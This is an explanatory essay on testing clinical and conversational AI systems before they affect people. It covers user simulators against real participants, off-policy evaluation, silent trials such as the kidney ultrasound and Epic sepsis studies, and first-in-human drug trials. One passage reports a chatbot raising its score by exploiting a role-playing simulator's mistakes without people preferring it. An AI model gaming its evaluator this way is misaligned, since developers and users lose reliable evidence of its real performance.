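Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. They acknowledge that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. The models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, so more medical knowledge could hardly have improved that result. Users could have benefited more from models that asked better questions and gave clearer advice. Newer models may well do both better, but testing this requires human participants.

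In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers answers the objection about old models by arguing that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. One such study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure comes from only four written cases, each in 16 versions, and argues that part of the measured failure depends on how the test words its questions and restricts the answers. Both studies gave written cases to models and did not repeat the experiment with people, so they don't test the step at which most of the information was lost.

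No one seems to have published a repeat with people and current models. The closest study is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to its entry at Veeva, the trial compared people who used the DeepSeek chatbot with people who used a search engine. Its results would be useful for comparison, though a model available in mid-2025 is no longer current either.

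### Thirty-one simulators against 451 people

τ-bench is a customer service benchmark in which a chatbot handles requests to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order, while a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, using the same 165 tasks and the same chatbot, based on GPT-5.2.

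To compare simulators with people, they built an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores with equal weight. Four concern behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at a time, how they express uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each of these combines several measurements, scored by

100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

where m is the simulator's value and h is the human one. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The formula gives that measurement a score of about 7 out of 100. The fifth score compares how often the chatbot succeeded with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings they gave it afterwards.

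The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated customers were generally wordier and more polite than real ones, and they gave names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, where a real customer might just mention wanting to return something. People complained more, whereas simulators tended to suggest another approach when a conversation went badly.

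All this made the tasks easier for the chatbot. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but with most of the general-purpose simulators its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the most favourable simulator would expect the chatbot to fail in 22% of tasks, but it would fail in 36% with people.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, slightly above the much stronger GPT-5.1 at 73.5, and GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-4o-mini. The index tended to rise with general ability only among the GPT models. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learnt about people. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

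The index gives writing style as much weight as the chatbot's success rate, although a developer would care much more about the success rate. It also compares averages, so a simulator could score well even if it varied much less than people do. The success rates are easier to interpret, but the benchmark's automatic check is a crude measure of success. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful.

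### More favourable results

Dou and colleagues got better results by giving each simulator much more information about a particular person. Their 909 conversations came from 107 people who used nine chatbots for help with math problems or writing. For each conversation, a model extracted a profile of the user, including what they understood, what they wanted from the document, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. The simulator then replayed the task with that profile.

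They sorted the conversations into 27 groups by chatbot and by difficulty or type of document, and checked whether the simulated conversations put the groups in the same order as people's ratings did. With profiles, the rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. This is good enough to narrow down a list of candidate chatbots. But the profile came from the same conversation the simulator was trying to reproduce, and no such conversation exists before a first trial.

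In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues judged user simulators by the chatbots they helped train. They trained copies of one small chatbot by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator that each copy practised with. One simulator was a model instructed to role-play a user. Another was the same model, trained further on messages that real users had sent to chatbots, taken from the public WildChat collection. Other language models scored the practice conversations. Finally, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two chatbots side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

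| Chatbot | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on real messages | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Practised with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Practised with the simulator trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the chatbot's score by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for the trained chatbot over the original. This is the same problem of a policy exploiting its simulator's mistakes, here measured with people. The second chatbot did improve, but 58% is a modest win, and participants were judging help with writing, where a bad response does little damage.

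Suh and colleagues also found that using a larger simulator trained on real messages produced a significantly better chatbot, at least on a benchmark built from real conversations, but using a larger role-playing model did not. They think this is because a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without writing more like a person, while a larger model trained on people's messages captures more of how people write. This fits the finding from customer service that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how realistically it simulates users.

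### What separates the cases

Data from real users seems to explain much of the difference. Simulators given only a role made chatbots look too good in the medical and customer-service studies, and practice with one produced no clear gain in the writing study. Profiles and training on real messages both helped, but the data has to suit the task. Zhou and colleagues tested four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, one of them on WildChat, and all four scored below the best general-purpose models. They seemed to have trouble following the detailed instructions for each customer's role, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

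The studies also tested different things. Dou and colleagues checked only the ranking of their groups, while Bean and colleagues compared actual success rates. A simulator can get the ranking right and still get the success rates wrong, as with robots.

Testing with people can also be cheaper for many chatbots than its reputation suggests. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, roughly £3,000 in total, and nobody acted on advice about a real illness. Cost seems a poor reason to skip human testing altogether when a few thousand pounds can reveal a failure this large, especially since some companies otherwise discover such failures by testing updates on the public.

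### AMIE: from simulated patients to a clinic

Google refined its diagnostic chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in conversations with simulated patients, then tested it with actors trained to play patients, as medical schools do when they examine students. In those tests, AMIE matched or exceeded primary care doctors in several respects. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage, in which 100 adults used AMIE before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025.

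AMIE asked about the patient's symptoms in a text chat, summarised its understanding so that the patient could correct it, and presented possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor. Its questions address the first failure in Bean and colleagues' transcripts, because patients did not have to know in advance which symptoms mattered. A doctor supervised every chat live by screen-sharing and had to interrupt if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if they received a request to stop. The doctor also spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. After the first ten patients, recruitment paused while staff reviewed all the data.

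The researchers also limited who could take part. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints because the earlier simulated tests had not covered them. Two patients still turned out during the chat to want help with excluded matters, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, although their appointments were booked for other reasons.

Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 completed chats. By the arithmetic for clean simulated runs, this puts the rate of such stops below about 3% for similar patients under similar supervision. Brodeur and colleagues report, however, that the supervisor stepped in with a remark in three chats, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician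 relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. It also notes that the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company.

For the 98 patients who also saw a doctor, AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. The 90% figure may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because about half of the final diagnoses had no test to confirm them and the doctors who made them could read AMIE's list beforehand. Reviewers who did not know the source of each treatment plan rated AMIE's as safe as the doctors' but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither patients nor doctors saw AMIE's plans during the study.

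The second failure in Bean and colleagues' study, people's difficulty in choosing among a chatbot's suggestions, remains largely untested here because every patient was due to see a doctor who would make the diagnosis. A version that patients used alone at home would need its own trial. After 50 chats the system had become too slow, so the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss in performance, but each model's safety was tested on about 50 patients, which raises the upper bound for either one alone to about 6%.

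AMIE has since gained the ability to hold video consultations. Google went back to simulated settings for these, according to Palepu (2026) in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*.

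## Using real data before the algorithm acts on anyone

Simulated patients respond only in ways that their builders programmed or a language model generates. Hospitals and health apps hold records of real people and are continually collecting more. Developers can test an algorithm on this data without letting it affect anyone, either through off-policy evaluation on existing records or through a silent trial on live data.

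### Reweighting old records

Suppose a doctor gave a patient six units of insulin where a new algorithm would have given four. The record shows what happened after six units, but nobody can know what would have happened after four. Doctors probably gave four units to some similar patients, though, and off-policy evaluation gives more weight to those records.

The basic method is importance sampling. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write it as

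V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ

V̂ is the estimated value of the new policy, meaning the average reward it would earn. N is the number of patients in the records, Rₙ is the total reward in patient n's history, and wₙ is that history's weight. The weight compares the new policy, πe, with the policy that produced the records, πb:

wₙ = the product, over all decisions t, of πe(aₜ | sₜ) / πb(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the patient's recorded state at decision t and aₜ is the action that the doctor or app took. Each π gives the probability that the policy takes that action in that state.

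With a single decision the arithmetic is simple. Say an app sent a reminder to exercise with probability 0.5, and a new policy would send it with probability 0.8. Records with a reminder get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and records without one get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If 30% of people exercised after a reminder and 20% without one, the estimate is

0.5 × 1.6 × 30% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 20% = 28%

which is what the new policy would achieve at those rates.

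The estimate is correct on average if three conditions hold. First, the old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one might take. Second, researchers must know how likely the old policy was to choose each action. An app that randomises can log these probabilities, but doctors don't choose doses at random, so researchers have to estimate them, a difficulty that *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* raises for hospital data. The third condition, which is the hardest to meet, is that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

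### Causes that nobody wrote down

An invented example shows what happens when this condition fails. Half of a hospital's patients are very ill and half are less ill. Doctors can see the difference, but the records don't contain it.

| | Received the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Less ill | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The drug saves lives in both groups. But most of the patients who received it were very ill, so 25% of treated patients died, compared with 16% of untreated ones. Off-policy evaluation on these records would predict that 16% of patients would die if no one received the drug and 25% if everyone did. The true figures are 25% and 17.5%. The evaluation would therefore rank the worse policy higher, and more records would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

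Statisticians call this kind of influence a confounder. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that a dataset contains every confounder, so clinicians have to judge whether something important is missing. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, argues that hospital records rarely contain them all. One of its examples is the clinician's overall impression of a patient, which can affect treatment without appearing in any field of the record.

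Data from a micro-randomised trial such as ADAPT is much better in this respect, because the app chose each action at random with probabilities it could log. Developers of low-risk apps therefore have a good reason to randomise some actions in an early study, even if they have no new algorithm to test yet.

### Ten decisions and five usable patients

Another problem with randomised records is that each patient's weight is a product over every decision. Suppose an app made ten yes-or-no decisions for each patient by tossing a fair coin, while the new policy always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the app differed from the new policy even once, that patient's record gets a weight of zero. The chance that all ten decisions match is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the whole estimate would depend on about five out of 5,000 patients.

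Each of those five patients has a weight of 1,024. If the reward is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, each good outcome among them adds 1,024/5,000, or about 0.2, to the estimate. Six matching patients who all did well would give an estimate of 1.23, although no policy can have a true value above 1.

Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N. In this example, the estimate is the share of good outcomes among the matching patients, which is three out of five, or 60%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 95%. Dividing by the weights makes the estimate somewhat biased in small samples.

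In less extreme cases, nearly every record has some weight but a few dominate. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns that the effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of records. A common formula for it is

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If one of a thousand records has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about four.

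The method works much better when the new policy resembles the old one. If the app had made the new policy's choice 90% of the time, about 35% of patients (about 1,740 of 5,000) would match on all ten decisions. The method also works better for bandits, which assume that reminders have no delayed effects. If the developers accept that assumption, they can weight each decision separately and use about half of the 50,000 decisions.

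### A lower bound for deciding whether to try a policy

A policy can have a high estimated value because the few records that match it happened to turn out well. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) therefore argues that developers need a lower bound on the policy's value that is correct with a confidence they set beforehand. In the general technique, called high-confidence off-policy evaluation, developers try the new policy only if this bound is higher than the current policy's value.

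*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses a bound that holds whatever the distribution of the rewards, as long as they have a known maximum. In its standard form it is

L = X̄ − √(2S² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

X̄ is the average of the weighted rewards, S² is their variance, n is the number of patients, and b is the largest possible weighted reward. δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too high, here 5%. The table compares the ten-decision example with a version in which the app makes only one decision per patient.

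| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching patients out of 5,000 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Good outcomes among them | 1,500 | 3 |
| Largest possible weighted reward (b) | 2 | 1,024 |
| Estimated value | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Lower bound (L) | 0.56 | −2.1 |

The two estimates are almost the same. If the current policy has a value of 0.50, the first version gives the developers a good case for trying the new policy. They learn nothing from the second, because everyone already knew that the value could not be below zero.

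Tighter bounds rely on approximations. One method treats the estimate as normally distributed. Another, the bootstrap, recalculates the estimate on thousands of random resamples of the records and takes a low percentile. All of these intervals account only for chance. In the example with the very ill patients, enough records would produce a very narrow interval around the wrong death rate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore goes too far, for hospital records, in suggesting that a narrow interval centred above the current policy's value is a sign that deployment is safe.

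Off-policy evaluation is also harder for an algorithm that keeps learning, because its policy in week four depends on responses it would have received in the first three weeks. In 2011, Lihong Li and colleagues at Yahoo described a solution for bandits that recommend news articles. They run the algorithm through a log of random choices. When its choice matches the logged one, it learns from the logged reward, and they skip the other entries. With two equally likely actions, this keeps about half of the log. Li and colleagues assumed that each visitor arrives independently and that past recommendations don't change how later ones work. Without those assumptions, the weight is a product over every decision in the trial, of which there were 7,000 in the earlier example of 50 participants.

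### The AI Clinician

The best-known use of off-policy evaluation in medicine concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to choose both doses.

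Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital and divided each into four-hour steps. A clustering program sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 possible actions, and the researchers excluded actions that doctors had rarely taken in a given state. Survival scored 100 points and death scored minus 100. They built 500 models from different clusterings, chose the one with the highest 95% lower bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

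The policy suggested only one action in each state, so most histories would have had a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore evaluated a softened version that takes the suggested action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions, which gives every history some weight. But a single disagreement with the doctors still makes the new policy's side of the ratio about 2,400 times smaller, so softening adds very little information. The team also repeated the evaluation with 500 different estimates of how the doctors had behaved, and the AI policy's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of them.

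The estimated values are easier to judge as death rates. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion:

value ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

where m is the death rate, T is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.99 for the AI Clinician. With about 14 steps, the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%. The actual rate in the test hospitals was 16.4%, so the conversion works well. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. Taken literally, better doses of two treatments would prevent about nine in ten deaths from sepsis. That is very hard to believe, and the estimate is probably much too high even if the policy is a good one.

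Gottesman's group, which included Komorowski and two other AI Clinician researchers, tried several estimators on a similar set of 19,275 Boston patients. Results from the unweighted estimators varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100. An estimate from a learned model of the patients valued one policy at 70, even though 50 would mean that nobody died. Weighted estimators gave more sensible numbers, and one seemed to show that the learned policy did better than the doctors. That advantage disappeared with a weighted estimator that didn't rely on a model.

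The policies were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the clustering with a different random start, using 100 states, the new policy agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Some policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the data linked aggressive treatment to bad outcomes and included very few cases of minimal treatment for comparison.

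In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues trained their own version and found that, in most runs, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that weighted importance sampling evaluates such a policy only on patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from this, since it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

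The objection about the data and the explanation are both fair, but neither changes the main point that the method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above normal care. Researchers recognised the error in this case because no doctor would withhold all fluids and vasopressors from patients with severe sepsis. They would find it much harder to spot a smaller error of the same kind in a policy that looks sensible.

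In the same reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that their patient model closely reproduced the death rate, at 22.47% against 22.5% in the data. But they had run the model with the doctors' own policy, so the match shows little about what would happen under a different one. They also showed that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. The recommendations were therefore less unusual than critics had feared, although in nearly a third of the states doctors had taken the recommended action 5% of the time or less.

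The 2018 paper's second argument was that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the AI's suggestions. As with RL-DITR's insulin doses, this is weak evidence, because a patient who suddenly gets worse is likely to receive unusual doses and is also more likely to die.

Komorowski and colleagues called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and asked for tests with real-time data. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) later defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and counted how often the system and the doctors made decisions that fell under them. The system did so less often than the doctors for three of the four. Such a count can't show that patients would do better, but it needs no reweighting and a doctor can easily check the definitions.

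### GLUCOSE: estimates and comparisons

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe GLUCOSE in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. The algorithm recommends an hourly insulin dose on the first day after heart surgery. They trained it on records from 5,228 patients in Boston and tested it on records from 920 others there and 649 elsewhere in the United States. The training method penalises doses that the records don't support, and no recommendation can exceed 10 units an hour.

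| Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Average return of 0.00, against −1.29 for the doctors (Boston), and −0.63 against −1.02 (elsewhere) | An estimate, since no patient received GLUCOSE's doses |
| Glucose stayed in range longest when the doctors' doses matched GLUCOSE's | An association in the records |
| Average distance from two endocrinologists' doses: 0.90 units, against 1.97 for the treating doctors (Boston), and 1.90 against 2.24 (elsewhere) | A comparison with clinicians on paper, 10 patients in each group |
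| Ratings for safety, effectiveness and acceptability as good as or better than those of eight clinicians | A blinded comparison on the same 20 patients |

Desman and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation for the estimates. In this method, a program learns from the records to predict the total future reward after any dose, assuming GLUCOSE chooses all later doses. This avoids the exploding weights, but the estimates rely on extrapolation for doses that doctors rarely gave. Doctors gave exactly the recommended dose 27% of the time in the Boston test data and 20% elsewhere.

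The Boston estimate is also biased upward because the researchers trained 200 models and kept the one that did best on those same 920 patients. In the other hospitals, the estimated advantage over the doctors fell from 1.29 to 0.39. This figure is more reliable, but it covers a selected group because the researchers excluded 4,838 patients whose records did not show their exact drug doses.

Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers defined the reward. An hour with glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL adds 0.2 points, but an hour at 100, which is normal for a healthy person, subtracts about 0.5. The Boston doctors and GLUCOSE disagreed most at about 140, where the doctors gave 5.9 units on average and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The reward is defensible because 140 to 180 is a common target in intensive care, but doctors who aimed somewhat lower lost points when they reached their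 target.

The comparisons with clinicians don't depend on this extrapolation. They were also fairly strict, because the endocrinologists could see each patient's whole day, including the resulting glucose levels, while GLUCOSE had only the data available up to each hour. Senior intensive care doctors, who also saw the whole day, came slightly closer to the endocrinologists than GLUCOSE, though the difference was not statistically significant. The comparisons covered 20 patients and no doses were given, so they show only that specialists find the recommendations reasonable. Desman and colleagues ask for a silent deployment next, followed by a clinical trial.

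### What a silent trial involves

For a silent trial, engineers connect the algorithm to the hospital's live data the way they intend to connect it later. The algorithm therefore can't use a laboratory result that hasn't arrived yet, whereas some of the laboratory values the AI Clinician used would not have reached the doctors in time. The staff treating the patients never see the outputs. A separate team stores the outputs and later compares them with what happened.

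*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. The model estimates each child's risk of sudden deterioration from signals such as heart rate. Hospital records don't contain the true risk, partly because good care prevents many deteriorations. Under the protocol, medical trainees who are not responsible for the child's care therefore go to the bedside and scan a code. They enter their own estimate of the risk before the screen shows the model's. They then correct the model's latest estimate if they disagree and explain why.

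The team planned to measure how closely the model agrees with the trainees, what its failures have in common, and whether it does worse for some age groups or for families with a different first language. They also planned to log every system breakdown. In an earlier test of the data pipeline, half of the results arrived within 4.6 seconds, but one in ten took longer than 64 seconds.

Tonekaboni and colleagues set the length of their silent trial at six months, long enough to include up to 1,200 patients and some rare events. It is better to stop after a set number of cases than on a set date. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a team needs roughly 140 patients who have the condition, however long that takes. The team should also decide beforehand what result would end the project.

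### A kidney model that failed on a file format

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report a completed example from the same hospital. They had trained a model to predict from an ultrasound image which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need an operation. In many infants, the swelling goes away without one.

They measured the model's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to one that didn't. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on held-back images from the original data. In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, it scored 0.50 on 523 kidneys. At the chosen threshold, it flagged all of them, including the 387 that needed no surgery.

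The team looked for differences between the two datasets. The new patients were younger, 35 weeks old on average instead of 61, and more of the affected kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney helped only slightly. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to 0.85.

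The researchers had found this fix by studying data from the first silent trial, so they needed new patients to check it. They retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91. Readers of the original results could not have guessed that a file format would matter so much, and in an ordinary trial doctors would have seen a warning for every infant. The score is limited because it was calculated using surgeons' decisions about whether to operate as the correct answers, so a model that copied their mistakes would also score well.

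### The Epic sepsis model

Many American hospitals skipped this step with a model that predicts sepsis. Epic Systems supplied the model with the patient-records software that many of them use, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a thorough test. Kwong and colleagues cite it as an example of premature deployment.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients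 to find one case. The model could have helped most with the 183 sepsis patients it flagged to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

A hospital could have collected all of these figures by running the model silently for some months, without anyone acting on an alert. Fewer stays would have been enough to show that most alerts were false.

Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. This training gives each hospital a slightly different model, which makes a local silent trial more important.

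In a later Michigan study of the original version, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found a fault that an ordinary silent trial could miss. The model's AUROC was 0.62 across all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a related test or treatment. The model had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In a silent trial, doctors still order tests as usual, and those orders enter the live data, so evaluators have to check whether each prediction came early enough to be useful.

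### Efforts to set a standard

Adelaide University's review of silent trials, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, found that some trials reported only technical measures of little clinical use. Others did the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinic. The researchers want silent trials to become mandatory. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review from July 2026, also found that methods vary and that no standard exists.

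The Adelaide review is part of CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which aims to write guidance through an international consensus process. CANAIRI's leader, Melissa McCradden, previously worked at the Toronto children's hospital and calls the silent trial there an "algorithm graveyard", according to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*. She considers ruling out algorithms that fail to be the trial's main use, because hospitals can then concentrate on those that work at least in a basic sense.

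McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, want silent trials to examine more than accuracy. Their list includes data security, the choice of alert thresholds, fairness among local patients and how the tool fits into staff routines. CANAIRI proposes the name "translational trial" for this wider version. Most of the list makes sense, and thresholds are much easier to set before anyone receives an alert. Staff routines are more doubtful, because researchers can observe them during a silent trial but can't see how they change once staff see the tool's outputs.

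### No reactions and no feedback

Neither off-policy evaluation nor a silent trial shows how people respond to an algorithm. Doctors can follow its advice, ignore it or take only part of it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of intensive care clinicians using advice based on the AI Clinician, points out that recommendations matter only if someone carries them out. Advice may also affect choices it doesn't mention. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) therefore sorts critical care doctors' decisions into treatments the AI mentioned, neighbouring doses and everything else. Tonekaboni's protocol captures a little of this by recording whether trainees change their estimate after seeing the model's, but the trainees are not making decisions about the child's care.

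The missing feedback matters much more for an algorithm that chooses actions than for one that makes predictions. The kidney model's output had no effect on whether an infant needed surgery, so the researchers could check its prediction in every case and retrain it on the results. With an insulin policy, researchers see the effect of its chosen dose only when the doctor happens to give the same dose. GLUCOSE's doses matched the doctors' in about a quarter of the hours in Boston, so a silent trial would hardly ever show a full day of its dosing for a patient who needed much insulin. If the matches were independent, 24 in a row would occur in about one in 35 trillion patients. The real chance is higher because matches tend to come in runs, for example when a patient needs no insulin for hours.

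An adaptive policy also needs those missing answers for its updates. Engineers can still let it learn from the doctors' choices during the silent period, which is a worthwhile test of the software. The test shows whether the weekly update runs, whether missing data breaks it, and whether one unusual patient shifts the doses for everyone. But the policy is then learning about patients under the doctors' care, and it may learn something quite different once it starts to act on its own choices.

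### Do patients have to consent?

In both Toronto projects, researchers used patients' data without asking each family. Kwong and colleagues had the hospital's approval and did not need written consent under the national rules. The ethics board for the intensive care protocol waived patient consent because the risk was minimal, since the children's care would not change, and because asking every family would have been impracticable with the staff available. The trainees took part voluntarily and received compensation. In the United States, silent studies typically qualify for a faster form of ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, though the board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

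The waiver also has a scientific reason. A silent trial is meant to test the algorithm on everyone who arrives. Families in the middle of an emergency are probably the least likely to sign a consent form, and leaving them out would remove many of the hardest cases.

The argument is weaker if people object in principle to this use of their data. In a survey by Kwong and colleagues, 68% of 44 respondents supported the use of AI in their care, but the sample was small and the question was about AI in general, not silent testing. A public notice and a simple way to opt out would respect those who object, with little effect on the trial.

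The waiver also depends on the algorithm using only data that the hospital already collects. If a silent trial needs extra blood samples, recordings of conversations or a phone's location, it affects the participants, and researchers should ask for their consent first. App developers will usually need to ask, because the data would not exist without the study.

"Minimal risk" is harder to defend if the hidden output turns out to be right. If the model shows a child's risk rising steeply and the doctors have not noticed, a trainee who sees this at the bedside can hardly ignore it. But an unproven model will also raise many false alarms, and the trial would no longer be silent if the trainee passed them all on. The team and the ethics board need to agree before the trial on who may alert the doctors and on what evidence. A reasonable rule would let the trainee call the treating doctor about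 anything worrying in the child's condition, while the model's score stays hidden.

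## How much evidence should come before the first human trial

After a successful silent trial, someone still has to decide whether to let the algorithm act on people. Drug researchers have faced similar decisions for decades, and their debate about them is more developed than any in computer science, partly because a few first human trials went badly wrong.

### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy young men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at a private research unit inside Northwick Park Hospital in London. TGN1412 was an antibody the company TeGenero hoped to use against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It binds to CD28, a receptor on white blood cells called T cells, and activates them without the other signal they normally need. In animals, it had mainly increased the number of T cells that calm the immune system.

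Six men received the drug and two received salt water. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) treated the six and reported their cases in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Severe headaches began about an hour after the infusions, followed by fever and falling blood pressure. The men's T cells had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling proteins that cause inflammation. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of these had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

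The staff started the infusions ten minutes apart, so the eighth man's began about 70 minutes after the first man's. By then the first man was already ill, according to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010).

TeGenero had given monkeys weekly doses of the drug of up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks, without visible harm. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the highest monkey dose. The company had chosen rhesus and cynomolgus monkeys because the antibody binds to their CD28 as strongly as to the human version. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) reports gene sequences from 25 monkeys in which the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human one, although critics had suspected a small difference.

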